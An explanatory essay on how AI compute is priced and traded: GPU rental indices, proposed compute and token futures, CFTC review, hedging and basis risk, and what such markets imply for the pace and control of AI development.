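# How trading compute as a commodity affects progress toward AGI and who controls it

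## What it means to treat compute as a commodity

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to develop, train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips that run by the thousand in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. A company that needs compute can buy chips or rent time on somebody else's, and renting is now common enough that specialist firms publish indices of rental prices. Exchanges also want to list compute futures, which are contracts that set a price now for compute in a later month. Srinivasan reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026) that exchanges were still preparing to launch these futures in late October 2026.

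Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, predicted in May 2026 that "a new asset class will be buying futures of compute" (Preston, 2026, *'There's no AI bubble' says BlackRock's Fink*). In a keynote that March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called tokens, the units in which companies bill for AI models, "the new commodity" (Nvidia, 2026, *Transcript*). Both men have a business interest in the idea, because BlackRock is investing tens of billions of dollars in data centres and Nvidia sells the chips that go into them.

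Whether such a market changes how fast AI advances, or who directs it, depends first on what exactly people are buying and selling.

### Three uses of one resource

AI developers use compute for research experiments, training and inference. An experiment tests an idea, often on a small model, to see whether the idea is worth trying on a larger one. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time a customer uses it.

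AI developers spend only a small part of their research budget on training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These figures are less precise than the decimals suggest because they depend on assumptions about rental prices and how busy the chips were, but those assumptions would have to be far off for final runs to account for most of OpenAI's spending.

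A company that already knows what works could therefore skip much of the exploration and catch up for a fraction of the leader's cost. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share isn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Inference is the other large use of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI worked out from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

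The same chips can largely do all three jobs, so a developer has to choose how to use them. An hour of computing used to serve paying customers can't go toward the next model. A rental market adds the option of renting that hour to someone else. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with SpaceXAI.

### From chip to finished work

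Huang often describes AI as a cake of five layers, which Nvidia's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'* lists as energy, chips, cloud data centres, models and applications. Anyone following prices needs a slightly different chain. Chips go into data centres, which supply hours of chip time. That time produces tokens, and the tokens add up to finished work.

Chips already have a unit and a price, but the market for them is hardly competitive. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts Nvidia's share of AI chips at 80% to 95%. Data-centre landlords charge by the kilowatt, because electrical power limits how many chips a building can hold. The property firm CBRE reported an average rate of $194.95 per kilowatt per month in 2025, with only 1.4% of capacity vacant.

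A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip that Nvidia adapted for AI.) The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. Nvidia reports that an H100 on a one-year contract rented for about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and about $2.35 in March 2026, and it cites the increase as proof that its products hold their value. Its newer B200 chips cost between $5.30 and $7.05 an hour.

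At this point the chain forks. Some GPU-hours go into making a model, and Denain and Wu's method shows how the hourly price turns into the price of a training run:

cost = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per hour × share of that capacity in real use) × price per GPU-hour

A training run of 10^25 operations needs about 11.2 million GPU-hours on chips that have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and achieve a quarter of that peak. That costs $22 million at $2 an hour, or $34 million at $3. Nobody sells the resulting model by the unit, and a large developer may never sell it at all, but keep it and charge for its use.

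The other GPU-hours go into running models, where the unit is the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model reads or produces. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The last link, finished work, has no common unit, because a repaired program or a drafted contract may take few tokens or many, and customers disagree about when the job is done.

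### What economists require of a commodity

Economists use "commodity" more narrowly than most people, who mean anything bought and sold in bulk. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) uses the economist Dennis Carlton's definition, under which the units must be similar enough to substitute for one another and the market must be large enough for strangers to trade them anonymously. This requires a standard grade, so that buyers don't have to inspect the goods, and many buyers and sellers, so that no one of them sets the price. Storage often helps too, since traders can hold supply when prices are low and sell it when they are high, but it isn't essential. Electricity is hard to store in bulk and still has a mature futures market.

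Kelly Littlepage, whose company OneChronos is building a compute market, argues in Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity" because it is not interchangeable, storable or transportable. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges, is more cautious. Its preliminary view, given in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), is that compute may not yet have the interchangeability, standardisation and volume of trade that such markets usually need. Prices vary with the provider, the region and the type of contract, most of the money is spent through private deals, and a few dominant firms may be able to influence the price.

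Compute is hard to grade because chips are not fully interchangeable. Epoch AI, a research institute, counts compute in H100-equivalents. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the method divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a similar unit for trading, one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for an hour, with fixed coefficients for converting other chips to it. Peak speed is easy to look up, but a ratio of peak speeds would treat Nvidia's H800 as equal to the H100. The H800 has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips, so Denain and Wu assume that developers get less work out of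 it.

Littlepage's objection is right about compute in its raw state, though I doubt wheat would have passed the test either before anyone graded it.

In the nineteenth century, exchanges standardized the terms for quantity, quality and delivery until price was the only thing left to negotiate, according to a Supreme Court passage in the CFTC's request. Compute is partway through that process. An hour on a named chip is the closest thing to a commodity in the supply chain, but it still lacks an agreed grade and a broad public market.

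Xing makes the bolder argument that buyers can swap one provider's tokens for another's of equal capability, much as refiners swap grades of crude oil. But Xing also reports that prices for equivalent tokens can differ more than tenfold, which is not ordinarily true of grades of crude oil. Huang expects tokens to separate into tiers, from a free service up to perhaps $150 per million tokens.

Commodification means turning something into a standard unit that people can price, buy, sell and finance on a market. Commoditisation means that rival products become interchangeable, so sellers compete on price and their margins fall. Either can happen without the other. Tokens from models as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, were commoditised without needing a futures exchange. By Xing's figures, their price fell from about $60 per million to under $1.50 in two years, partly because new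 entrants started price wars. Nvidia hopes for commodification without commoditisation. In its August 2026 post on financing, it calls its compute "fungible" and "unique" in the same sentence. By "fungible" it means that many different customers could use the same data centre, which reassures a lender who may have to find a new tenant but doesn't make a rival's chips an acceptable substitute for Nvidia's.

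### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers dispute both definitions. For AGI, they disagree about which tasks count, whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert, and whether it qualifies if it costs more than the worker it matches. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which on a plain reading includes manual jobs and excludes any skill that nobody pays for.

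Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it depends on how widely people can use a system as well as on what the system can do. If a developer trained a model that could do any office job, but the world had only enough chips to run ten thousand copies, the model would count as AGI and the economy would stay much the same. Transformative AI therefore requires compute both to build the system and to run it at scale.

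The IAPS essay notes that models have improved for more than a decade as developers increased training compute by several orders of magnitude, but that nobody knows whether this will continue. If compute can eventually be converted directly into many kinds of cognitive labour, as the essay suggests it may, the price of renting a chip would start to behave like a wage.

### Four powers over AI development

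Control over AI can usefully be divided into four powers, which different parties may hold: owning the chips, using them, deciding what to train on them, and being able to stop the work.

Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's most advanced AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave. The owner collects the rent, chooses who can rent the chips next when a lease ends, and takes the loss if the chips lose value. Even a lab with a rich parent company isn't guaranteed the use of its parent's chips. Google rents out or assigns to other work much of the compute that its own lab, Google DeepMind, might want.

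Whoever has the use of the chips usually decides what to train. MiniMax buys all its research compute from cloud companies but decides which models to train. A customer who buys tokens has much less control, because they get a share of the chips' output but no say in what the developer trains next.

The power to stop is the most widely spread of the four. A developer can halt its own training run, a company that rents out compute may be able to cut off a customer, and a government can keep chips from reaching another country, as the United States does with its export controls on China. A commodity can be traded and still be embargoed when few producers control the supply. The IAPS essay uses the example of oil, which the United States denied to Japan in 1941, to respond to people who call compute an abundant global commodity and conclude that controlling it is futile. Advanced chips depend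 on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Which of these four powers change hands depends on the type of trade. Renting chips transfers their use and most of the say over training. Selling a data centre transfers ownership, subject to any existing leases. A futures contract that settles in cash transfers none of the four, because its holder receives money rather than chip time. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle this way at first.

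### Three routes from market to outcome

A compute market could matter most directly by changing how much compute companies build. Carmen Li, who runs the price-index firm Silicon Data, told Semafor that financing is difficult because nobody knows how to measure the risk. A published price and a way to insure against its fall could make lenders more willing to lend, which would lead to more data centres if funding is what limits construction. In May, however, Fink complained about shortages of power, chips and memory. Where those shortages are the limit, cheaper credit may mostly raise the price of those inputs.

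A market could also change who gets compute. Semafor presents the hopeful argument that banks might back a smaller challenger if it could hedge its largest cost. It also quotes Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, who says the largest technology companies benefit from opaque and bundled prices. These companies have little reason to help create a transparent market, and without them it may have too little trading to be useful to the challenger.

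Trading compute as a commodity could also make AI financing more fragile. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so investors who finance them are betting on what the old ones will still earn. Nvidia says it may cover part of that risk, up to 25% of a project. Research on other commodities, summarised by Xing, found that an influx of index investors made prices more volatile and spread shocks from one commodity to another. If the same happened with compute, a drop in the rent on an H100 could hurt lenders with no other connection to AI, and developers would then find it harder to borrow for the next data centre.

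## How a market price for compute is made

Only the buyer and seller know the price of most rented compute. A company that needs a few thousand chips asks several providers for quotes, negotiates the lease length and extras such as storage, and signs a private contract. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, describes the market as large and increasingly active but fragmented. When CME Group (2026), a major operator of futures exchanges, announced its compute futures, Carmen Li of Silicon Data said in the press release that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same capacity without knowing which had the better deal.

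Cloud companies post hourly rates for chips that customers can rent on demand and return at any time, but the larger sums go through long contracts. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Compute Desk Wants to Give GPU Hours a Price Tape* (2026), the dominant contract runs for several years and commits the buyer to capacity long before anyone knows what demand will be. Anyone who wants to publish a single price for renting an H100 therefore has to estimate it from posted rates, which large customers can usually bargain down, and private deals, which the parties have little reason to disclose.

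### From private deals to an index

Publishers of compute indices use different price data. Silicon Data collects prices from cloud companies, hosting data centres and private rentals, and publishes a daily figure for each of several chips, as Yang reports in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货*, a Chinese article on the CME launch. Compute Desk, a startup that raised $45 million in November 2026, uses invoices for fixed-term contracts, so its figures reflect what customers paid rather than what sellers asked. Ornn, another startup, tracks spot prices, the going rate for immediate use. The three companies' figures for the same chip on the same day can differ without any being wrong, because an hour on demand and an hour within a year's lease are different goods.

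The publisher then has to adjust for differences between deals so that their prices can be compared. Suppose one invoice covers 500 H100s in Texas for a year, and another covers 64 H100s in Frankfurt for three months at $2.90 an hour, with faster links between the chips. If the publisher estimates that the short lease added $0.30 and the better network $0.15, the Frankfurt deal enters the index at $2.45. A ten-cent error in either estimate would change the adjusted price by ten cents. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reports that Compute Desk corrects for configuration and location in this way, converts the results to a common anchor and also considers sellers' asking prices. Brett Harrison, whose company Architect Financial Technologies plans to list futures on the index, calls it a "smooth, averaged index".

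Publishers also have to choose a unit. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, CME originally planned in May 2026 to convert every chip into H100-hours. The contracts it announced in August instead track the H100 and the B200 separately, and Compute Desk also keeps a separate index for each generation of Nvidia chip. This avoids having to decide how many H100-hours a B200-hour is worth, but it splits trading among several smaller markets. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in a unit based only on processing power, 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for one hour, whichever chip does the work. At peak speed, an H100 supplies a little over three of these units an hour.

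Instead of rental prices, an exchange could base its futures on the price of the chips themselves, which rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 for an H100 during the 2023 shortage. Xing thinks this would be harder. Nvidia replaces its chips every 18 to 24 months, so a buyer who took delivery after a year might receive a nearly obsolete chip. Nvidia's pricing decisions would also largely determine the contract's value.

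### The contracts and the regulator

Each CME contract represents a month's rent of one chip, which EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) gives as 730 GPU-hours, a twelfth of a year. At $2.35 an hour, one H100 contract is worth $1,715.50. The two contracts follow Silicon Data's H100 and B200 rental indices and come under the rules of NYMEX, the CME exchange best known for oil. They settle in cash, so at the end of the month one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the index.

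Several rivals have similar plans. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has announced two contracts with different index publishers, according to the software company Trading Technologies. Accounts of Architect's plans differ. Trading Technologies describes perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, on Ornn's index, while Transformer describes futures on Compute Desk's index.

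| Exchange | Index publisher | Planned contract |
|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | Monthly futures on H100 and B200 rents, settled in cash |
| ICE | Ornn | Futures on spot rents, settled in cash |
| ICE | NativX | Futures on an index that adjusts for energy |
| Architect | Ornn, Compute Desk | Perpetual futures on daily rents, among others |
| Nodal Exchange | Compute Desk | Futures on two generations of Nvidia chip, settled in cash |

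CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026 if the CFTC, the American futures regulator, allowed it. An American exchange can either certify to the CFTC that a new contract complies with the law or ask the CFTC to approve it. Either way, the contract must not be "readily susceptible to manipulation". Eight days after CME announced its date, the CFTC issued the request for comment doubting that compute was yet standard enough for such a market. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained that CME faced a long review while the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product.

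The GPU futures did not launch in October. Campbell, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that approval would not arrive in time, and the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to the end of 9 November, because it considered the issues novel or complex. The CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request by late October, according to Srinivasan. Duffy was by then hoping for approval "sooner rather than later", Basar (2026) reported in *CME on Track for Record Year*.

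The new deadline passed with no public sign of a decision. On 12 November, two executives of Marex, a broker that intends to trade compute futures, wrote in *AI's Trillion-Dollar Blind Spot*, published by Chief Investment Officer, that CME still planned to launch in the coming weeks. On 23 November, Nexithon Technologies said that Nodal, Architect and a third partner of Compute Desk were going through their own regulatory process. As of early December 2026, the CFTC appears not to have ruled on CME's contracts, and no new date for trading to begin appears to have been set.

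### What a hedge covers and what it leaves out

A hedge is a second position that gains money when the first loses it. Suppose a developer will need 1,000 H100s for a month and fears that rents will rise before then, so it buys 1,000 contracts at $2.35 an hour. The index settles at $2.80, and the contracts gain $0.45 an hour, but the provider has raised the developer's rent by $0.60.

- Hours covered: 1,000 chips × 730 hours = 730,000 GPU-hours
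- Gain on the futures: ($2.80 − $2.35) × 730,000 = $328,500
- Extra rent: $0.60 × 730,000 = $438,000
- Left uncovered: $438,000 − $328,500 = $109,500

The futures cover three-quarters of the increase. They don't cover the rest because of basis risk, the risk that the price the developer pays moves differently from the index its futures follow. The developer's chips may be in a region where power is short, have better networking than the chips in the average deal in the index, or come from a provider that knows the developer can't easily move.

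Basis risk can also make a hedge worse than no hedge. If the index had fallen by $0.45 while the developer's rent fell by only $0.20, the developer would have lost $328,500 on the futures and saved $146,000 on rent, for a net loss of $182,500. Without the hedge, it would have kept the full $146,000. Neoclouds, the newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, also face basis risk. They sell futures to protect themselves against falling rents, so if the index rises while their own rents fall, they lose on both.

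The standard remedy is to change the number of contracts. If the developer knew that its rent moved by $4 for every $3 move in the index, it could buy 1,333 contracts, and its gain of about $437,900 would cover almost the whole increase. But it would need a long record of both prices to know that ratio. The indices are new, and a developer that renegotiates its lease once a year may have only two or three past rents to compare with them.

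Even if prices matched perfectly, the developer would still be exposed to changes in how much compute it needs. Jasper Zhang, who runs the compute company Hyperbolic, points out that a firm can hedge its rent and still end up paying for machines it no longer wants. EconoTimes reports that Zhang proposes a market where firms could resell unused reservations. In Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025), Kelly Littlepage of OneChronos similarly says that spot markets would make every buyer a potential reseller.

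In a shortage, the developer has the opposite problem, because it has $328,500 but can't find the chips. Futures that settle by delivery would help, but someone has to check that the machines work. Compute Desk is building a service that tests and grades clusters of chips before they pass from seller to buyer. One of its investors says the service is already settling deals. Nexithon Technologies takes this to mean early and limited activity, partly because Compute Desk reissued its announcement the same day and removed references to third parties from the passage on physical settlement.

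Every hedge also needs someone to take the other side. Neoclouds that fear falling rents are natural sellers to developers that fear rising ones, but they won't always want to trade the same month in the same quantity. Frank Partnoy, a law professor at Berkeley who used to design financial products for Morgan Stanley, told Transformer that such a market needs "enough people willing to bet against you", and many of them will be speculators with no connection to data centres. They and the developer will both post collateral, and the exchange will demand more from whichever side is losing.

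### Why the usual futures formula fails

For goods that keep, a simple formula ties the price of a future to the price today:

futures price = spot price × (1 + interest) + cost of storage

If compute could be stored like copper, with an H100-hour at $2.35, interest at 5% and a year's storage at $0.05, a one-year future should cost about $2.52. If it traded at $3.00, traders could borrow money, buy and store hours today, and sell futures on them, locking in a profit of about $0.48 an hour. They would keep doing this until the gap closed.

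Nobody can store compute to sell later because, as the blog post *intelligence futures* puts it, "every unused GPU-hour vanishes forever". A one-year future could therefore trade at $3.00 or $1.50 while chips rent for $2.35 today, and no trader could make a riskless profit by storing hours.

The chip itself lasts, which creates a weaker link between prices. A one-year H100 lease covers the same hours as twelve consecutive monthly leases, so it should cost roughly the same. Publishers can use the same logic to work out future rents from leases of different lengths. If a six-month lease costs $2.60 an hour and a twelve-month lease costs $2.35, the implied rent for the second six months is $2.10, ignoring interest, because the two halves have to average $2.35. A series of such rents is called a forward curve, and Silicon Data publishes curves that reach up to 36 months ahead. These curves make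 future rents consistent with one another but don't determine their overall level.

Yang attributes the point about storage to a recent study of compute asset pricing, apparently Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026). In the passages that the CFTC quotes, Bandi starts from the two sides of the rental market. The supply side reflects what it costs to build and run data centres, including chips and energy. The demand side reflects what training and inference are worth, which depends on how productive AI applications are and how widely people adopt them. Without storage to anchor it, the price of a future depends on what traders expect of these forces and what they charge for bearing the risk:

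futures price = expected spot price + risk premium

Economists have long treated electricity this way. Bandi cites a standard model, Bessembinder and Lemmon's *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets* (2002), in which the premium can be positive or negative. Ordinary variation in the spot price pushes the futures price below the expected spot price, while the chance of rare, extreme spikes pushes it above, because retailers that have promised customers a fixed rate will pay extra to protect themselves from a spike. An AI company that sells monthly subscriptions and rents chips at a floating rate is in much the same position.

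### How far rents have moved

Compute rents move enough to be worth hedging. The one-year H100 rate that Nvidia reports rose by 38% in the five months to March 2026, from $1.70 an hour to $2.35, even though the chip first shipped in 2022. A developer that leased 1,000 H100s for a year in March agreed to pay about $5.7 million more than if it had signed in October. Rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200, rose faster. The blog post *the financialization of compute* puts them at $2.75 an hour in mid-February 2026 and $4.08 in mid-April, a 48% rise.

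These figures are hard to combine into a single price history. Nvidia quotes $5.30 to $7.05 an hour for a B200, well above the blog's $4.08, and the figures alone don't show how much of the gap comes from later dates and how much from different kinds of contract.

Current rents are also hard to pin down, because Nvidia's H100 series stops in March, at $2.35, and traders get the indices mainly through data services such as the Bloomberg Terminal. The limited evidence from later in 2026 suggests that compute stayed scarce. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that Silicon Data's forward curve sloped upward in August, which means that rents for later months were higher than for earlier ones. Nexithon Technologies cites an estimate by the consultancy BCG that the world is short of about 13 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and that rents in 2026 have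 routinely reached $20 million to $30 million per megawatt per year. If a B200 uses about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a megawatt runs 500 of them and BCG's range works out to $4.57 to $6.85 an hour per GPU. That is close to Nvidia's range for the B200, but it gives no current price for an H100.

### Whether the price would reveal expectations about AI

Supporters want compute futures to provide information as well as protect budgets. Bandi writes that they would allow markets "to aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy", and the CFTC quotes the line with apparent approval. Supporters reason that traders who expect AI to become much more useful should also expect more demand for compute and bid up contracts for later months. Anyone could then read traders' forecast from the futures curve, much as people read expected interest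 rates from bond prices.

This is plausible for demand over the next few months. It is much weaker as a forecast of AI progress, mainly because progress can move the price in either direction. A more capable model attracts customers, which raises demand for chips. But a more efficient algorithm does the same work with fewer chips, and a better chip makes older ones less valuable, so either could lower the rent on an H100 in a year of rapid progress. In January 2025, an efficient model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek set off a fall in share prices because investors doubted that the industry would need so many expensive chips. Harrison gives the usual reply that for 30 years, cheaper computing has led people to use more of it. If that continues, efficiency will eventually raise demand, but a trader who is right about progress could still lose money before then.

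Supply also makes forward prices hard to interpret. A high price for next summer could mean that traders expect a leap in what AI can do, or that they expect electrical transformers and power connections to arrive late. *Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand*, a post on a forum for British investment professionals, treats the forward curve as a measure of whether the supply of compute will outgrow demand. This more modest use is better because it depends only on the balance between supply and demand. Dina reports that Li looks at spot rents, the forward curve and the resale value of chips together for signs of oversupply. The token futures Xing proposes would come closer to pricing what the chips produce.

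The forward curve is also shorter than people would like. It extends three years at most, and by then Nvidia will probably have replaced its current chips at least once. A price for H100-hours in late 2029 would mostly measure what people will pay for seven-year-old hardware. Even over a few months, the risk premium makes futures prices a less reliable forecast. If neoclouds rush to sell futures because their lenders insist on it, the price will fall below what traders expect, and a reader who takes it for a forecast will underestimate future compute prices.

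Transformer reports that the Compute Desk figures used in the index come from independent neoclouds and leave out the private deals of the biggest AI companies. Those companies know most about what the next models can do, and the CFTC believes that private agreements account for most of the market's value. Some of their knowledge can still affect prices. A frontier developer that runs short of compute may rent from neoclouds and push up the index, and anyone who learns of its plans could use them to trade futures. But the information affects the price only if it will change the rents that the index covers. If a developer doubled its compute through a private contract for new data centres, the index might hardly move.

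Differences between supposedly identical chips add noise. Silicon Data found that the performance of rented Nvidia chips can vary by up to 38% in real conditions. If the slowest machine does 38% less work than the fastest, a customer who pays $2.35 for an hour on it is paying the equivalent of $3.79 for an hour of full-speed work. This variation is another source of basis risk for an individual hedger. It matters less for the index as a forecast, because fast and slow machines roughly average out as long as the mix stays the same.

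The CFTC is more worried about manipulation. Some published prices rely on rates that providers post themselves. In its request, the CFTC asks what would stop a provider from changing its posted rate, moving capacity to or from a venue that feeds the index, or declining to trade while the publisher is collecting prices. Invoices are harder to falsify than posted rates, but they can still mislead. David Wender, a former trader who now works on a standard unit for compute, describes a provider that charges a high price for its chips and secretly gives the customer a discount on storage.

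Suppose the provider bills $2.80 an hour for an H100 instead of $2.35 and takes the extra $0.45 off the storage. The customer pays the same total as before, so this costs the provider nothing. If the deal makes up a tenth of the index by volume, the index rises by four and a half cents. Someone who holds 100,000 contracts, worth about $172 million at $2.35 an hour, gains almost $3.3 million. In a market with many trades, one deal would rarely make up that much of the index. Compute Desk says it runs no trading book, which removes one conflict of interest. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data.

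Earlier markets in things that can't be stored have a mixed record. The energy company Enron tried to trade broadband capacity around the turn of the century and failed. Electricity trading survived, but Enron's traders used private contracts and influence over physical supply to engineer shortages in California, where wholesale costs rose by 800%. Compute futures would trade on regulated exchanges, with collateral behind every position, so Enron's private dealing is less likely to be repeated. But regulating the exchanges doesn't give the CFTC power over the companies that own the chips. Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer, "We do not oversee technology firms." In its request, the CFTC asks whether it should permit a future at all when the settlement price comes from data that the agency may be unable to observe or verify.

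## From computing time to intelligence sold by the token

Most companies that use AI pay by the token for a model that another company runs, and never rent a chip. A bank that wants summaries of its contracts doesn't care whether an H100 or a B200 produces them, as long as they are accurate and arrive quickly. If buyers like this could switch freely between different companies' tokens, they would be trading in intelligence, and chip time would be one of the inputs used to produce it.

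### How a GPU-hour becomes a token price

A company that sells tokens has to spread the rent of each chip over the tokens that the chip produces:

price per million tokens = GPU-hour price ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation × (1 − margin))

Utilisation is the share of the full-load output that the company sells. The margin is the share of the price left after paying for the chips.

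Several companies sell tokens from Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Two days after the release, ModelIndex's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers. Amazon charged $3 per million output tokens, and the cheapest provider charged $2.70.

Suppose a provider rents B200s at $6 an hour, which is within the range Nvidia quotes. Suppose also that each chip can generate 4 million Ergo tokens an hour at full load, and that the provider sells 60% of them. The last two figures are assumed for this example.

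- Tokens sold: 4 million × 60% = 2.4 million an hour
- Chip cost: $6 ÷ 2.4 = $2.50 per million tokens
- Margin at a price of $3: $0.50, or 17%

If utilisation fell to 50%, the chips would cost $3 per million tokens and the margin would disappear. At 80%, they would cost $1.88 and the margin would be 38%. If utilisation stayed the same but rents rose 38%, as H100 rents did up to March 2026, the chip cost would rise to $3.45 and the provider would lose money on every token. The provider could serve more customers on each chip, but each would wait longer for an answer.

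The example leaves out the cost of training, which most of Ergo's providers never paid. Xing divides that cost by the number of tokens the model will ever sell. If a model costs $100 million to train and sells 100 trillion tokens, training adds $1 to the cost of each million tokens. If it sells ten times as many, training adds ten cents.

Even if Anthropic's Fable 5.2 needed five times as much chip time per token as Ergo does in the example, the chips would cost $12.50, leaving 69% of Fable's $40 price for training, research and profit. The fivefold figure is a guess, but the chips would have to cost far more than $12.50 to account for the full price.

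### A futures contract on tokens

Xing proposes that exchanges trade futures on tokens as well as on chip time. The contracts cover a "Standard Inference Token", one token from a model at least as good as OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo was in January 2024. The model has to score 86% on a test of general knowledge, 67% on a programming test and 92% on school mathematics. Contracts settle in cash against an index of providers' prices, which weights providers by volume, up to 30% each, and adjusts each price for model quality.

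A token of a given quality is the same whichever chip produces it, so token futures avoid the obsolescence that Xing sees as a problem for chip futures. Tokens are also what most software companies pay for. A company that buys tokens and hedges with GPU futures takes on basis risk, because the supplier can raise its margin or keep token prices up while GPU rents fall.

In a simulation of 10,000 price paths, Xing finds that token futures cut the standard deviation of a company's annual costs from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens. Xing puts the reduction across three scenarios at 62% to 78%, although the variance figures in the same paper imply 53% to 70%. Either would be a useful hedge, but the simulated prices come from an equation Xing chose, not from any company's bills. The contract also needs to be larger, because each one covers only a million tokens. At Xing's starting price of $2,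 a company that spends $1 million a month would have to buy half a million contracts to cover a month's use.

The main objection is that tokens from different models aren't worth the same. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that input token prices across 318 models ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million in March 2026. Xing's quality adjustment multiplies each price by the standard model's test score and divides it by the score of the seller's model. Because no score can exceed 100%, this can't correct for such a wide price range. If the index used the general-knowledge test, the adjustment would multiply the price of a model with a perfect score by 0.86. Tokens priced at $40 per million would then enter the index at $34.40, and tokens priced at $3 per million from an equally high-scoring model would enter at $2.58, as though they were the same good.

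A token is also not a fixed amount of work. Each developer decides how its models divide text into tokens, and some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) reports an objection by Dave Friedman to taxing tokens: providers could reduce the token count without changing what the model does. Providers could distort a token futures index in the same way.

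The cost of a finished task is a better measure. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses and compared it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi cost $1.58 per attempt, 12% more than Ergo's $1.41. It also succeeded less often, 58.6% of the time compared with 65.4%, so each success cost $2.70, 25% more than Ergo's $2.16. An exchange would struggle to use this measure, because someone would have to judge every result.

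Xing thinks token futures could launch in 2027 or 2028, but by then the fixed grade, GPT-4-Turbo's standard, would be three or four years old and few companies would need to hedge it. An exchange could keep raising the standard, but then the price would be for a different product each year, a problem wheat exchanges didn't face because grain improved more slowly.

### Cheaper capability, expensive frontier

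The price of a fixed level of capability falls quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole tests on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. This method counts the extra tokens that reasoning models use, which a comparison of prices per token would miss. For models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on a test of difficult science questions and 11.7 on a mathematics test. Their estimate for software repair was 4.7, but it rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all. Epoch AI had earlier estimated declines by factors of 9 to 900 a year, using prices per token and a period that included the industry's first price cuts.

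Gundlach and colleagues also separated the causes. On the science questions, better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of about 3.2 a year and cheaper hardware by about 1.4. Their comparison of all models with open-weight ones suggests that competition contributed a factor of only about 1.15. On the mathematics test, the same comparison suggests a factor of 2.5 for competition. One of the better algorithms is mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Du gives the example of a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes about an eighteenth of the computing it would take with all of them.

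These rates matter for AGI because they affect how soon people could afford to use it widely. If the first system able to do a day of skilled office work cost $1,000 a day to run, and that cost fell five- to tenfold a year, it would be $100 to $200 a day after one year. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold for such a system.

Using the best model has meanwhile become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because each improvement required enough extra tokens to outweigh the fall in token prices. List prices for the best models have not fallen steadily either. Du estimates that prices for the cheapest models halve every 1.1 years, though with a lot of scatter, and finds almost no trend for flagship models. Tunguz (2026) reported in May that Google's prices were tripling each year,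 while Anthropic's had stayed level or fallen.

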